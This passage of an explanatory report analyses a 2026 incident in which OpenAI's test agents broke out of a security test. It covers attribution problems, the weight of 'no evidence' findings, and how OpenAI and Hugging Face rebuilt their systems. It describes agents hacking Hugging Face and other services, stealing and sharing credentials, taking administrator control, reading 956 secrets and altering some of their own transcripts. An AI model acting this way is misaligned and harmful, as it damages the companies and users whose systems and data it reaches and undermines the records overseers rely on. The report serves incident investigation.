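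| 25 September | Swarm traces | also Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, which agents had searched |

Hugging Face already had more than 17,000 recorded events on 16 July, so the later detail probably came more from interpreting those events and from OpenAI's records than from finding many new ones.

The later accounts don't contradict the July disclosure, but anyone who took its "several credentials" as the outer limit of the agent's access would have set that limit too low. With the production database credentials, for example, the agent could have read everything they open. Hugging Face's statement that the only customer records read were about search queries therefore depends on logs that would have shown any other reading of the databases. In its summary, Hugging Face mentions logs from the dataset-processing machines, the programming interface and a compromised container, but not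 the databases' own access logs. The statement may well be right, but those logs would make it much stronger.

The agents also modified a private Hugging Face repository on 13 July. They proposed the change for review, which set off an automatic workflow that ran their code. Nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face's July statement that its container images and published packages were "verified clean" is consistent with this, but it didn't cover private source code. The workflow resembles the build service in the example, because the agents' code could run without anyone accepting it.

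Swarm traces described many of its findings as previously unknown, meaning unknown to the public. Hugging Face told the researchers that it already had the material and knew the agents had used link shorteners. It had not known about this particular list of links, which had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials in the list, but the links also exposed details of its internal systems, which it asked the researchers to remove from the published data. An investigator can therefore know which secrets an agent read without knowing every place the agent copied them.

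The same comparison gives some idea of how complete Hugging Face's record was. If one group independently finds 100 items and another group already has 95 of them, the second group's record is probably about 95% complete. Hugging Face's reply suggests that its record was close to 100% complete for activity that passed through these links. But Hugging Face made the comparison itself, the researchers hadn't decoded everything, and the result may not apply to activity that left no links.

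The effects on other organisations are less clear. On 7 August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked four other services, whose details were still undisclosed. OpenAI's later report describes two cases in detail, one involving a user's storage account at an unnamed company and the other a machine that a customer was renting from the cloud provider Modal.

### Where attribution failed or came late

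Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs used the same credential for the package server, so the credential didn't identify which agent had made a request. OpenAI removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the server. Sharing the credential made the earlier activity harder to attribute, but it doesn't explain every difficulty in the following days.

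During the intrusion, agents signed their messages with names they had chosen. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a group project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. To find a message's author, the researchers looked for the transcript where it was written. The transcripts didn't include a time for each action, so they estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

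Hugging Face had a similar problem. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials and shared them with the other agents. A log of requests made with one of these credentials would normally identify its owner, not the agent using it. Hugging Face's summary refers to the intruder as "the agent". Hugging Face's evidence could link an action to the intrusion, but identifying which of about 700 agents was responsible required OpenAI's transcripts.

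The two companies spent several days investigating the same event without realising it:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and reported that it didn't know which model was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems.
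- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is the discovery on 20 July. The credentials linked the two investigations, just as a commit fingerprint can link the virtual machine's log to the build service's. A matching credential alone is weaker evidence than a matching fingerprint, because several intruders could have copied the same credential. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the server's name, so it is unclear whether the companies could have made the connection sooner.

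OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The responders had attributed the activity correctly, but incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of agents communicating with each other.

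On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights there. The earlier agents had therefore made possible the changes that the later agents went on to make. An investigator who examined only the runs from the week of the intrusion, or only the models involved in it, would have missed this connection. That day, agents also read 956 secrets from a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys, which further extended the outer limit of what agents could have touched. Wijk and colleagues' remit ended on 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for this part of the account.

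### What "no evidence" means

Companies often report finding "no evidence that" something happened. The value of that finding depends on whether the event would have left a trace, whether the trace survived, and whether somebody looked in the right place.

Let p be the chance that the event happened, judged before the search, and d the chance that the search would have found it if it had. After a search that finds nothing, and assuming no false alarms, the chance that it happened is

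p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

In the earlier private-key example, p was 50% and d about 99%, so a clean log reduced the chance to about 1%. With the same p and a d of 50%, a clean log reduces the chance only to 33%. If nobody searched, d is zero and the chance stays at 50%, even though "we found no evidence" would be true.

The value of d depends on the search as well as the records. Suppose a collection contains 90% of the agents' activity, and an automated search finds 80% of the relevant events in it. Then d is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and a negative result reduces the chance from 50% to only about 22%.

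Four negative findings from the July incident show how much the details matter:

| Finding | What the investigators searched | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps | not described | a change made with a user's stolen credential, which could look legitimate |
| OpenAI found no evidence that another test run had used a software image altered by an agent | records not named | use of the image on a machine with missing logs |
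| OpenAI found no evidence of effects at the unnamed storage company beyond one user's account | records not named | activity visible only in that company's own logs |
| Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing messages on the board | transcripts up to 13 July | changes on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages |

Wijk and colleagues give the most useful of these negative findings because they name the records and the period and explain what they couldn't rule out. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights that would have made changing the messages relatively easy. The researchers thought such changes unlikely, partly because agents had little reason to make them.

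Showing that something didn't happen takes stronger evidence than showing that it did. Matching fingerprints can show that something wasn't changed, and a protected, tested log can show that it wasn't read. Hugging Face's phrase "verified clean" suggests that it checked the images and packages directly, although the disclosure doesn't describe a check. Modal itself confirmed that nobody had compromised its cloud platform. Because Modal has the relevant logs, its statement is better evidence than OpenAI finding no problem there would be.

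A search of the transcripts is also less reliable if agents could have altered them. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but they acknowledged that they might have missed subtler changes. OpenAI reported that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records. Until somebody explains the difference, an investigator should look for another record of any important result that appears only in a transcript.

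Sometimes the right answer is that we can't tell. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) used public data to study other reported activity by OpenAI agents, including attempts to get into Australian government systems. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so they concluded that public information couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. The sensitive data therefore stays in A ∩ U.

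### What the companies rebuilt or replaced

OpenAI made its first repair before the intrusion. On 5 July, it took the compromised package server offline and kept a copy of the server's storage. A rebuilt server was running the next day, and security tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents used a different weakness in the new server to reach the internet. Rebuilding had removed the agents' old accounts and programs, but the new server still ran software with undiscovered weaknesses.

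The second repair went much further. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories they had used for messages and shut down six containers they had started. It also reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. Because these steps dealt only with what the investigators had found, OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage, in line with the earlier rule for systems where an agent may have had administrator rights. It later removed the package server from this research environment.

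OpenAI also shut down the models. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run using the main model's family was off, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The trade-off described earlier supports replacing credentials even when no record shows that an agent read them.

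The claim that Hugging Face rebuilt a third of its infrastructure is unconfirmed. Its original disclosure mentions only rebuilding "the compromised nodes", meaning the affected machines, and neither that disclosure nor OpenAI's report gives a fraction. The figure of 41 workers counts places where agents ran code, not machines rebuilt, so it can't confirm the claim either. Checking the claim would require the number of machines rebuilt and the total number in use.
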